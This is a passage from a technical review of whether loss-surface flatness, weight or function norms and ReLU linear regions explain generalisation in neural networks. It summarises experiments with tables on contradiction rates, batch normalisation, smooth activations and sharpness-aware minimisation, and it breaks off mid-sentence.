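The most informative complexity measures to compare are the parameter norm and the function norm. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, so rescaling the weights changes it. The function norm depends only on the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, so two networks that compute the same function always have the same function norm. It is the square root of the sum of squared outputs, after subtracting each example's average output across the classes. Outputs of 3, 1 and −1 become 2, 0 and −2, which add 8 to the sum.

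The next table gives contradiction rates for both norms, using either the trace of the adaptive Hessian or its counterpart with σ = 0.5.

| Networks | Parameter norm, curvature at a point | Parameter norm, σ = 0.5 | Function norm, curvature at a point | Function norm, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
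| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| ResNet18 and VGG13, with and without batch normalisation, pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

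The size of the perturbation can matter a lot. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, predictions from curvature at a point and the parameter norm were no better than chance, while larger perturbations reduced the errors to 3.4%. Kinks may be part of the reason, since curvature at a point misses them. The choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue mattered much less. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue with the parameter norm gave errors of 59.0% at a point and 5.6% with σ = 0.5.

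This improvement did not occur in every setting. With batch normalisation and SGD, ResNet18 and WideResNet had low contradiction rates at both scales. For the vision transformer without layer normalisation, larger perturbations worsened the results with the parameter norm.

The function norm was more reliable when Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures. This makes sense because architectures differ in the number and size of their weights, and the function norm is not computed from the weights. However, they measure the generalisation gap in loss, not accuracy. Their networks all have a training loss near zero, so the gap is almost the same as the test loss, which rises when a network makes very confident mistakes. Doubling the outputs would change no predicted label but would double the function norm and roughly double the loss on a badly misclassified image. The function norm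 may therefore partly predict the confidence of the mistakes rather than their number.

No pair of measures explained generalisation in WideResNet without batch normalisation. The lowest contradiction rate was 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% error rate of the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether explaining this case requires better measures or a third factor.

### How one-factor and two-factor results can both be right

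In the invented example, sharpness with large perturbations orders one pair wrongly (C and D), and complexity orders another wrongly (B and C). The two-factor method, which combines the measures, makes no mistakes because it gives no prediction for either pair. When a flatter but more complex network generalises worse, a study of sharpness alone counts the pair as a failure, whereas the two-factor study leaves it out.

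The low contradiction rates therefore apply to only some of the pairs. In ResNet18 without batch normalisation, sharpness with σ = 0.5 alone misorders 19.1% of all pairs, and the parameter norm alone misorders 36.4%. These figures imply that the two measures agree, and so give a prediction, for only about 48% of the pairs, and the 3.4% is the error rate within that group. With the function norm in place of the parameter norm, the method covers about 67% of pairs; the function norm alone misorders 16.2%.

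Any two measures that are each better than chance are more likely to be right when they agree, so some improvement is expected. If sharpness and the function norm made mistakes independently, about 4.4% of their joint predictions would be wrong. The actual figure was 1.5%, so each measure tended to be right where the other was wrong. This supports the idea that sharpness and complexity carry different information.

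Some results in the two-factor study also agree with Andriushchenko and colleagues. Among its vision transformers with layer normalisation, the trace of the adaptive Hessian alone ordered 84.8% of pairs wrongly (τ = −0.70). The error rate fell to 26.6% (τ = 0.47) with random perturbations at σ = 0.5, but was 55.3% with the worst-case version. The size and type of perturbation are therefore a plausible reason for the disagreement. These results do not prove that Andriushchenko and colleagues looked too close to the minimum, because a perturbation of 0.2% in the worst direction is not directly comparable to random noise of 50%.

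### Sharper minima that generalise better

Two studies from 2025 challenge the flat-minimum idea more directly. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They compared ordinary training with training that added weight decay, data augmentation, SAM or a combination of these. Each version used the same ten sets of initial weights and the same data order, so any differences must come from the added methods.

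The networks trained with these methods often ended at sharper minima and still generalised better. They were also more robust to corrupted images and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, often led to sharper ones by these measures. The pattern appeared with both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, both of which are unaffected by rescaling whole layers.

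For CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues plotted 240 minima for each of two architectures. Flatter minima went with smaller gaps among networks trained without the extra methods, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Pooling such groups can reverse a relationship, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three ordinary networks have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10, 11 and 12 percentage points, while three regularised ones have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 4, 5 and 6. Then τ is 1 within each group but −0.2 for all six networks together, because every regularised network is sharper and has a smaller gap than every ordinary one.

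Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but sharpness increased as the gap shrank. Random labels also increased sharpness, by far more when it was measured by relative flatness. The experiment shows that a sharp minimum doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation. But each spacing is a different task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sharper of two solutions to the same task is better or worse.

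Confidence offers another possible explanation. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for curvature in the last layer of many convolutional networks. For one example, the trace of that layer's Hessian is

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ is the average input to the layer. With two classes and a confidence of 90%, the sum is 0.18. With 99.9%, it is 0.002, which makes the minimum 90 times flatter in this layer without changing the predicted label. Weight decay and augmentation tend to keep networks from becoming so confident on the training set, which could make their minima look sharper. This may not be the whole story, since Taleghani and colleagues found that networks that were flatter by a measure built on this formula tended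 to generalise better.

The sharpness measures in the regularisation study also describe curvature at a point or changes in loss over a very small distance. Larger perturbations might have given a different ranking, as they did for several of the architectures Cheng and colleagues tested.

Tiny perturbations cannot explain the other study's results. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured how far they could move from each minimum in 500 random directions before the training loss exceeded 0.1. They scaled the directions to the size of the weights and used the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding low-loss region. Volumes exaggerate small differences in distance. In a network with 100,000 weights, a 1% smaller radius makes the volume about 10⁴³⁶ times smaller.

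Networks were trained on different amounts of data, and the size of each network's low-loss region was then measured on the same small training set. When that set was 60 handwritten digits, networks trained on only those digits had larger low-loss regions than networks trained on all 60,000. Yet the networks trained on more data were far more accurate on new digits, at 97.7% compared with 67.5%. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. The loss landscape of a small dataset therefore contains sharp minima that generalise very well, but training on the small dataset did not find them.

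Fan and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that training usually ends in minima that occupy a large part of weight space. Adding data shrinks the large regions around poor solutions, so the comparatively small region around a good solution becomes one of the largest left. For a fully connected network on the digits, the largest distance Fan and colleagues could move in weight space fell roughly as n^(−0.18), where n is the number of training examples. A thousand times as much data therefore reduced this distance about 3.6-fold.

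In their experiments with a fixed training set, smaller batches and SAM both led to flatter minima, with larger low-loss regions, and better test accuracy. Adding mislabelled examples to the training set led to small regions and poor accuracy, so most sharp minima probably generalise poorly. The two findings are compatible because extra data provide information about the task that changing the batch size cannot.

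Their experiment on grokking is harder to reconcile with the flat-minimum idea, because the training data did not change. As a network learned modular arithmetic, its low-loss region shrank steadily, even before test accuracy began to rise, and the final network generalised much better than the early one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network implements a simple algorithm even though its solution is sharp in weight space. If so, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument from short descriptions can still hold, but flatness is a poor guide to description length.

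### Soft rank

The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both depend heavily on a few directions of very high curvature. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure that instead counts how many directions have substantial curvature. If the Hessian's eigenvalues are h₁, h₂ and so on, and λ is the strength of weight decay, the soft rank is

Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

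A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is much larger than λ, and almost 0 if its curvature is much smaller. With λ = 0.01, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.001 contribute 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.09, for a total of about 2.08. Increasing the first eigenvalue to 10,000 makes the minimum 100 times as sharp but barely changes the soft rank.

Rescaling also has little effect on soft rank when the affected eigenvalues stay far above λ. In the one-neuron example from the section on rescaling, the two minima have sharpness values of 2 and 100.01, but their soft ranks are 0.995 and 0.9999.

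Shoham and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples as the training set grows and weight decay becomes weak. With a soft rank of 500 and 10,000 examples, the gap would be about 0.05. The conditions are demanding:

- The loss must be the negative log-likelihood of a standard probability model, which includes cross-entropy and squared error.
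- The network must be calibrated.
- Its errors and its confidence must be uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs.

Modern networks often fail the second condition. In that case, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of the network's squared error to the uncertainty it expresses. A two-class network that always reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time has a ratio of about 10, so its gap would be about ten times as large as the soft rank alone implies. This ratio cannot be estimated from the training data. A network that gets every training example right with 99% confidence has a ratio of about 0.01 on those examples, even if it makes confident mistakes on new data.

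In experiments with three small architectures on three image datasets, the soft rank had a τ of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. As the theory predicts, the soft rank did worse among networks that had overfitted more. The high score also comes from pooling networks that differ in dataset, architecture, weight decay and amount of training data. Jiang and colleagues' depth example shows how such pooling can give a high score to a measure that only identifies the setting, and the soft rank's formula includes one of these settings, weight decay.

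### Why correlation cannot settle cause

As with decision regions, a setting such as step size could change both sharpness and the generalisation gap without either affecting the other. Changing one setting at a time doesn't rule this out, because that setting can still be the common cause.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps to predict which has the larger generalisation gap, once the values of up to two settings are known. The sharpness measure scaled to the weights scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, using the choice of settings that gave it the lowest score. This is slightly higher than the 0.050 scored by the true gap with five percentage points of noise, so sharpness carried some information beyond those settings. But the test never held more than two of the seven settings fixed, and the others could still explain the remaining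 link between sharpness and the gap. The test also depends on the assumption that settings affect the gap only through measurable properties of the trained network.

A measure can appear in a valid bound on test error without being a cause of that error. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier trained to separate two classes with the smallest possible weights. One can prove a bound on its test error that grows with the size of those weights, but multiplying them all by ten after training changes no predicted label and so leaves the error the same. The small weights result from how the data and the training method interact. Similarly, rescaling a ReLU network can change its raw sharpness without changing its test error.

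The matched runs of Mason-Williams and colleagues show that methods such as augmentation changed both sharpness and generalisation. They cannot show how much the change in sharpness contributed to the change in generalisation, if at all, because augmentation also directly trains a network to recognise a cat when the image is shifted.

Adding sharpness to the training objective is a more direct test, but Jiang and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. The added term can make the loss harder to minimise, and ordinary training may already limit sharpness, so that penalising it brings no further benefit. Better test performance with the penalty isn't conclusive either. Cheng and colleagues point out that weight decay often improves test performance, although the size of the weights doesn't reliably predict which of two networks generalises better.

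## Experiments that change the regions or the activation function

If linear regions affect generalisation, changing them while holding everything else fixed should change test accuracy. Nobody can do this exactly, because the regions depend on the weights. Any method that moves the activation boundaries also changes the function, and usually the training speed and the size of the weights.

### Drawing boundaries towards the data

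Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, add a penalty to the loss that pulls activation boundaries towards the training data. Let z(x) be a neuron's pre-activation, the value that enters the ReLU, and let a be its gradient with respect to the input. Within a linear region of the earlier layers, the distance from x to the neuron's boundary is

|z(x)| / ‖a‖

A small pre-activation therefore tends to mean a nearby boundary. Under mild conditions, each further boundary that crosses a small neighbourhood of x adds at least one region there. The penalty is

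α (1 − t/T) Σ λₗ ‖uₗ‖ / nₗ,

averaged over the batch, where uₗ contains the nₗ pre-activations of layer l, t is the current epoch and T the total number of epochs. The weights λₗ are larger for early layers. The penalty fades to zero by the end of training.

On toy problems with two inputs, where the regions can be counted exactly, the penalty increased the number of regions in every network tested. Training loss fell faster, and test accuracy was higher for most of training.

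Wei and colleagues then trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on ImageNet, with and without the penalty. They kept the optimiser, step-size schedule, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation the same. Validation accuracy was higher with the penalty early on, but the difference narrowed, and final accuracy was comparable or slightly higher. Keeping the penalty at full strength throughout gave worse final accuracy than fading it out.

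This experiment measures performance on new data, but the benefit is mainly faster training, and it is unclear whether the regions caused it. The vision transformer uses smooth activations and so has no linear regions, yet it showed the same early gain, which Wei and colleagues do not attribute to regions. The penalty can also fall without any boundary moving. For example, halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias halves both z and a, so the distance stays the same. Wei and colleagues checked the distances on the toy data and found that the boundaries had moved closer, but on ImageNet they neither checked the distances nor counted regions.

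The penalty was also very weak on ImageNet. If the pre-activations in ResNet-18 have a typical size of 1, the formula gives an initial penalty of about 0.0001, compared with a classification loss of about 6.9. The visible effect of such a small term is surprising.

### Forcing exponentially many regions

Hanin and Rolnick proved that random ReLU networks have far fewer regions than their depth allows. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) restrict the weights so that a network with d hidden layers has 2ᵈ regions.

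Each layer computes a triangle function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = a and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding one triangle into the next doubles the number of pieces, because every stretch that runs between 0 and 1 becomes a complete triangle. The network's output is a weighted sum of the waves produced at each layer. When a = ½ in every layer, subtracting the waves from x with weights ¼, 1/16, 1/64 and so on approximates x². Five layers give 32 pieces and an error of at most 0.00024.

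Training first adjusts only the peak positions and related scales, which preserves all the regions, and then adjusts the weights freely. In one test, the networks had five hidden layers of four neurons and learned a smooth curve from ten points. The table gives the lowest mean squared error on ten unseen points between the training points.

| Curve | Ordinary network | Forced regions | Reduction in error |
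|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 0.000241 | 0.00000565 | 43-fold |
| x¹¹ | 0.00214 | 0.000653 | 3-fold |
| sin(x) | 0.0000227 | 0.000000792 | 29-fold |
| tanh(3x) | 0.000160 | 0.00000509 | 31-fold |

The gains hold on unseen data, but the method was designed for smooth convex or concave curves, and the data contained no noise. Ordinary training also performed badly on this task. In a typical run of the experiments, about half of the ordinary networks collapsed because whole layers switched off.

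Milkert and colleagues also compared two versions of their method that both kept 32 regions during the first phase. Only one version tied the sizes of the waves together so that the output would approach a differentiable function as depth increased. On 500 densely spaced training points, that version's average error was about 5 times lower than the other's for x¹¹ and about 450 times lower for tanh(3x). The number of regions alone therefore cannot explain the method's success.

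Milkert and colleagues also replaced the fully connected layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and retrained them on ImageNet. The new version was ahead early in training, but final accuracy was comparable. The step size was 0.0001 for the ordinary network and 0.00001 for the new one, so the early lead may not be due to the regions. They conclude that their method probably won't improve classification much.

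### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation changes the regions as a side effect. It subtracts the batch mean μ from a neuron's pre-activation z, divides by the standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ(z − μ)/s + β

The neuron switches where this is zero, at z = μ − βs/γ. If β is zero, the boundary passes through the centre of the batch. Otherwise, its offset from the centre depends on β/γ and the spread of the batch. The neuron's original bias has no effect on the boundary.

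In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the regions in a window around two-dimensional data after 100 epochs and averaged the counts over ten runs.

| Data | Hidden layers | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantiles | 3 of 128 neurons | 29,351 | 161,100 |
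| Two moons | 3 of 64 neurons | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random points | 5 of 32 neurons | 2,617 | 38,255 |

To produce so many regions, boundaries must cross one another at many different points as well as pass near the data. Inside the window, 32 lines make 64 regions if they all meet at one point, but 529 if every pair crosses at a different point. For networks with one hidden layer, Qi and colleagues showed that at least 80% of the additional regions came from such crossings. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where they could not count all the regions, batch normalisation generally moved boundaries closer to the centre of the data.

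Most of this work measures only geometry. Validation accuracy rose faster with batch normalisation on two toy problems, but the experiment doesn't show that the regions caused this. Batch normalisation also makes training easier in other ways, and it changes the role of weight size because it nearly cancels the scale of a neuron's incoming weights.

### Harder tasks can leave fewer regions

Training on a harder task does not always produce a network with more regions. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square, each with a random label, and made the task harder by adding points. All the networks began with about 1,150 regions.

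| Training points | Regions after 10,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 68 |

With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. It has only about 2,300 weights and biases, so it would struggle to memorise so many random labels. The low region count therefore occurred in a network that had not fit its training data. The choice of optimiser also affected the count. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after training with the usual Adam optimiser and 962 after training with SGD.

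The labels are random, so this study measures geometry and training performance, not generalisation. The collapse was milder with three inputs, where a network of the same size had 6,163 regions after 100 epochs on 100,000 points, about half its initial number.

Qi and colleagues also cite Zhang and Wu (2020), who found that different training techniques could produce very different regions with similar test accuracy. This is a more relevant test, and it suggests that test accuracy does not depend strongly on the details of the regions.

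### Massive activations and robustness

Some networks develop massive activations, a few hidden values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that these values cause region migration. Humayun and colleagues observed this migration, in which activation boundaries move away from the data late in training.

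The distance from a layer's input u to a neuron's boundary is |w · u + b|/‖w‖. For w = (1, −1, 0.5), b = 0 and u = (0.5, 0.6, 0), the distance is about 0.07. If the last entry of u becomes 100, the distance grows to about 33, and no small change to the first two entries can switch the neuron. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation keeps every boundary at a chosen distance if every neuron gives it enough weight.

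The idea was tested by setting the largest activations of trained networks to zero. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under an adversarial attack, and local complexity is the number of boundaries near a data point.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
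| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M (language model) | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The test mainly measures robustness, not the generalisation gap. The weights are already trained and stay fixed, so differences in optimisation speed and weight size can't explain the result. The test is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, but weaker evidence that the boundaries cause the robustness, because setting a huge value to zero disrupts a network far more than removing a few ordinary ones. Fahradyan and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that replacing massive activations with their average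 value has almost no effect on performance, so the activations seem to act as fixed biases.

Layer normalisation offers another possible explanation in transformers. It divides a token's activations by their spread, so one huge value shrinks all the others and makes them less sensitive to the input. The proof does not cover normalisation layers.

### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

A more direct test is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation function, which removes the linear regions. In the ImageNet experiments of Dauphin and colleagues, ReLU and GELU versions of the same network had equal test accuracy when trained without a gradient penalty. Exact linear regions were therefore not necessary for good generalisation, and they did not obviously harm it.

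Language models offer comparisons at a larger scale. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), early models such as BERT and GPT-3 used GELU, and many current ones use SwiGLU. SwiGLU computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through the smooth function Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and multiplies the results. Nemotron-3 instead uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², whose pieces are quadratic, so the model has no linear regions in the usual sense either.

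*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) gives validation losses for small language models, each trained with three random seeds. The averages are below.

| Activation | 75 million parameters | 152 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.050 | 2.965 |
| Half SwiGLU, half ReLU | 3.049 | 2.955 |
| Half SwiGLU, half GELU | 3.038 | 2.946 |
| Squared ReLU | 3.032 | 2.943 |

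The mixture with GELU beat the mixture with ReLU by about 0.01 at both sizes, and it did better in four of the six matched pairs of runs. But runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 0.03, so this advantage could be due to chance.

Other comparisons also find small differences. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) changed only the activation function inside a gated layer. GELU had the best average zero-shot accuracy, at 46.74%, and ReLU's was slightly lower. In *Training nGPT* (2026), which tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU grew with scale and reached 1% of the training loss. The table shows the opposite order, so the better choice may depend on model size or other details of training.

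Even if smooth activation functions consistently outperformed ReLU, that would be little evidence about regions, because the activation function also affects how quickly a network learns. A ReLU neuron that is off for an example receives no gradient from it, but a GELU neuron usually does. When a language model sees most of its training text only once, its training and validation losses stay close together, so a lower validation loss mainly reflects faster learning, not a smaller generalisation gap.

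*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studies the generalisation gap in networks trained on adversarial examples. It ranks smooth activation functions by their largest second derivative, which is 2 for x·tanh(x), about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for Swish, and links lower values to less overfitting. This suggests that how sharply the activation function bends can matter in this setting, but each function still required a separate training run.

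### Smoothing a network after training

Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, avoid most differences in training by replacing ReLU in a network that has already been trained. Their replacement is

½ z σ(βz/(1 − β)) + ½ (1 − β) log(1 + e^(z/(1 − β))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). As β approaches 1, this becomes ReLU, and smaller values give a smoother bend. The first term lies below half of ReLU and the second lies above it, so averaging the two reduces the shift that either would cause alone.

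Across 17 image datasets, smoothing improved transfer accuracy by a relative 2.57% for ResNet-18 and 1.74% for ResNet-50. A relative gain of 2.57% would raise accuracy from 70% to 71.8%. On RobustBench, a benchmark of robustness to adversarial attacks and image corruption, accuracy rose by a relative 11.76% for ResNet-18 and 348.44% for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gain is possible only if accuracy started at about 22% or lower.

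This experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the kinks from those of optimisation speed and weight size, because all the weights can stay fixed in the robustness tests. The transfer tests separate them less well because they require a new output layer, as *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) explains in its account of the project. Hu and Balestriero also chose β by trying 50 values on the test set and keeping the best. One of these values, 0.99, gives a function almost identical to ReLU, so the chosen network could hardly do much worse than the original, and some of the reported gain may be due to chance. Smoothing also changes the outputs throughout the network, so a real gain could come from the new function values rather than from removing the kinks.

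### Which findings carry over to smooth networks

GELU differs from ReLU by 0.16 at z = 1 or −1, but only by 0.004 at 3 or −3. A GELU network is therefore nearly linear around inputs for which every pre-activation is far from zero. Swish behaves similarly, and *Ghost in the Kernel* notes that it approaches ReLU when its input is multiplied by a large constant. SwiGLU resembles ReLU less closely because it multiplies two functions of the input, so it can be curved even where its Swish part is almost linear.

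Measurements of where neurons change sign carry over best to GELU networks, because GELU bends most strongly at zero. Fahradyan and colleagues used such measurements to track region migration in transformers. Gamba and colleagues used absolute deviation to measure how far a function departs from a straight line, and this measure does not require kinks. Exact region counts do not carry over, and neither do proofs that depend on a finite jump in slope at each boundary.

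## Experiments that train for flatness

If low sharpness makes networks generalise better, a training method that lowers sharpness should improve performance on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known method of this kind. Experiments with SAM have the same weakness as experiments that move activation boundaries: a change that makes a network flatter can also affect how fast it learns, how confident its predictions are and how large its weights are.

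### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2021). Instead of the loss at the current weights, SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

Finding the exact worst point would take a separate search at every update, so SAM approximates it in four steps:

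1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary descent step, using the gradient from step 3.

Each update needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as an ordinary one.

With weights w = 10 and a = 0.11, the one-neuron network outputs 1.1 on the training example x = 1, y = 1, and the gradient is 1 for a and 0.011 for w. SAM's uphill step with ρ = 0.05 raises a to 0.16 and barely changes w. The output is then 1.6, and the gradient is 6 for a and 0.096 for w. SAM therefore speeds up the change in w about ninefold and the change in a sixfold.

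Gradient flow preserves w² − a² in this network, but SAM shrinks it. Near a perfect fit, each small SAM step reduces the difference by a fraction of about 2ηρ², where η is the step size. SAM thus slowly undoes an extreme rescaling and moves along the curve of perfect fits towards the flattest one, w = a = 1.

The kind of sharpness that SAM lowers depends on how it is run. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) shows that near a minimum the ideal SAM objective is approximately L + ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. According to *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023), SAM with one example per batch instead favours a small Hessian trace, if the step size and ρ are small enough.

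### Early gains and current use

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* credits sharpness-aware methods with state-of-the-art results on the CIFAR image datasets and better generalisation on various other tasks. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) fine-tuned pretrained language models of several sizes for 250,000 steps, and SAM improved the results at every size. They also used a faster approximation that cut the running time from about 2 times to 1.2 times that of ordinary training.

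More recent work has adapted SAM to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that keeps a model's original weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices, which are the only weights it trains. Perturbing both thin matrices at once does not give the worst perturbation of the full matrix. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the worst perturbation of the full matrix and applies it through one of the thin ones. It reuses a running average of earlier perturbations, so each step needs only one gradient. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it beat ordinary LoRA by 1.0% on average and full fine-tuning by 0.5%.

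*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, October 2026) applied SAM to reinforcement learning of language models. It builds on GRPO, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. This usually raises Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. But it can also concentrate the model on a few familiar solutions, so that Pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls below its level before training.

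Kim and colleagues added a SAM step at regular intervals to GRPO and to two of its variants, DAPO and CISPO. They trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested on five other sets. The table gives percentages averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and method | Pass@1, without SAM | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, without SAM | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
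| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3 | 16.3 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DAPO | 6.7 | 6.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CISPO | 6.7 | 6.6 | 47.4 | 48.7 |

Pass@256 rose in all six comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in each. The SAM-trained model was also flatter. Random noise in the weights raised its loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 for the model trained with GRPO alone. A SAM step took only 0.43% longer than an ordinary one, presumably because generating the solutions takes far longer than computing a gradient.

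It is less clear that flatness produced the gain, because Kim and colleagues also centred the gradients and varied ρ with the difficulty of the problem. SAM might also simply weaken the training. In a programming test, GRPO raised Pass@1 from 42.3% to 56.7% and lowered Pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%. With SAM, the figures were 54.5% and 89.6%, both closer to the untrained model's, as one would expect from less GRPO training. The mathematics results fit this explanation less well, because the SAM-trained Qwen model solved more of the problems at least once (67.5%) than either the untrained model (64.0%) or the model trained with ordinary GRPO (63.1%).

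### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur and colleagues tested whether SAM's benefits follow the largest Hessian eigenvalue. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, a larger ρ lowered the eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, a larger ρ still lowered the eigenvalue, but test accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell slightly. A residual network without batch normalisation behaved the same way. When they added batch normalisation to VGG-11, SAM helped at both batch sizes, though they ran this test with only one seed.

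Other ways of lowering sharpness gave similar results:

- **Step size.** In large-batch training, larger steps kept lowering the eigenvalue, which stayed close to 2/η, but beyond some point they no longer improved accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GELU did not change this.
- **Step size and batch size together.** With small batches, increasing both in proportion lowered the eigenvalue and left accuracy unchanged.
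- **Dropout.** In a small network trained on pictures of clothing, switching off up to 20% of the neurons lowered the eigenvalue and improved accuracy. Much higher rates lowered the eigenvalue further but reduced accuracy.

Some small-batch and large-batch networks also had about the same largest eigenvalue but clearly different accuracy. A low value therefore cannot be the reason small batches or SAM work. Kaur and colleagues note that other measures, such as the trace, might behave differently. Wen and colleagues' result on single-example batches is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since SAM may lower a different kind of sharpness when batches are small.

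Wen and colleagues studied the trace directly, in two-layer ReLU networks. Every training input was a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two, so the other 28 were irrelevant. They asked whether the flattest networks that fit the data all generalise, and whether SAM, run on 100 training examples with a batch size of one, finds one that generalises.

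| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does the SAM-trained network generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

The middle column gives theorems, and the last column gives experimental results. Without biases, the flattest solutions also have small weights, and their error shrinks roughly as d/n for d inputs and n training examples. The theorem for batch normalisation requires a special training set, but SAM generalised without one. The trained network relied mainly on the two relevant inputs. The first-layer weights for each had a norm of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

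Adding biases changes the answer because a neuron can then respond to a single training example, as in neural shattering. For an exact fit under squared loss, Wen and colleagues proved that the trace is at least

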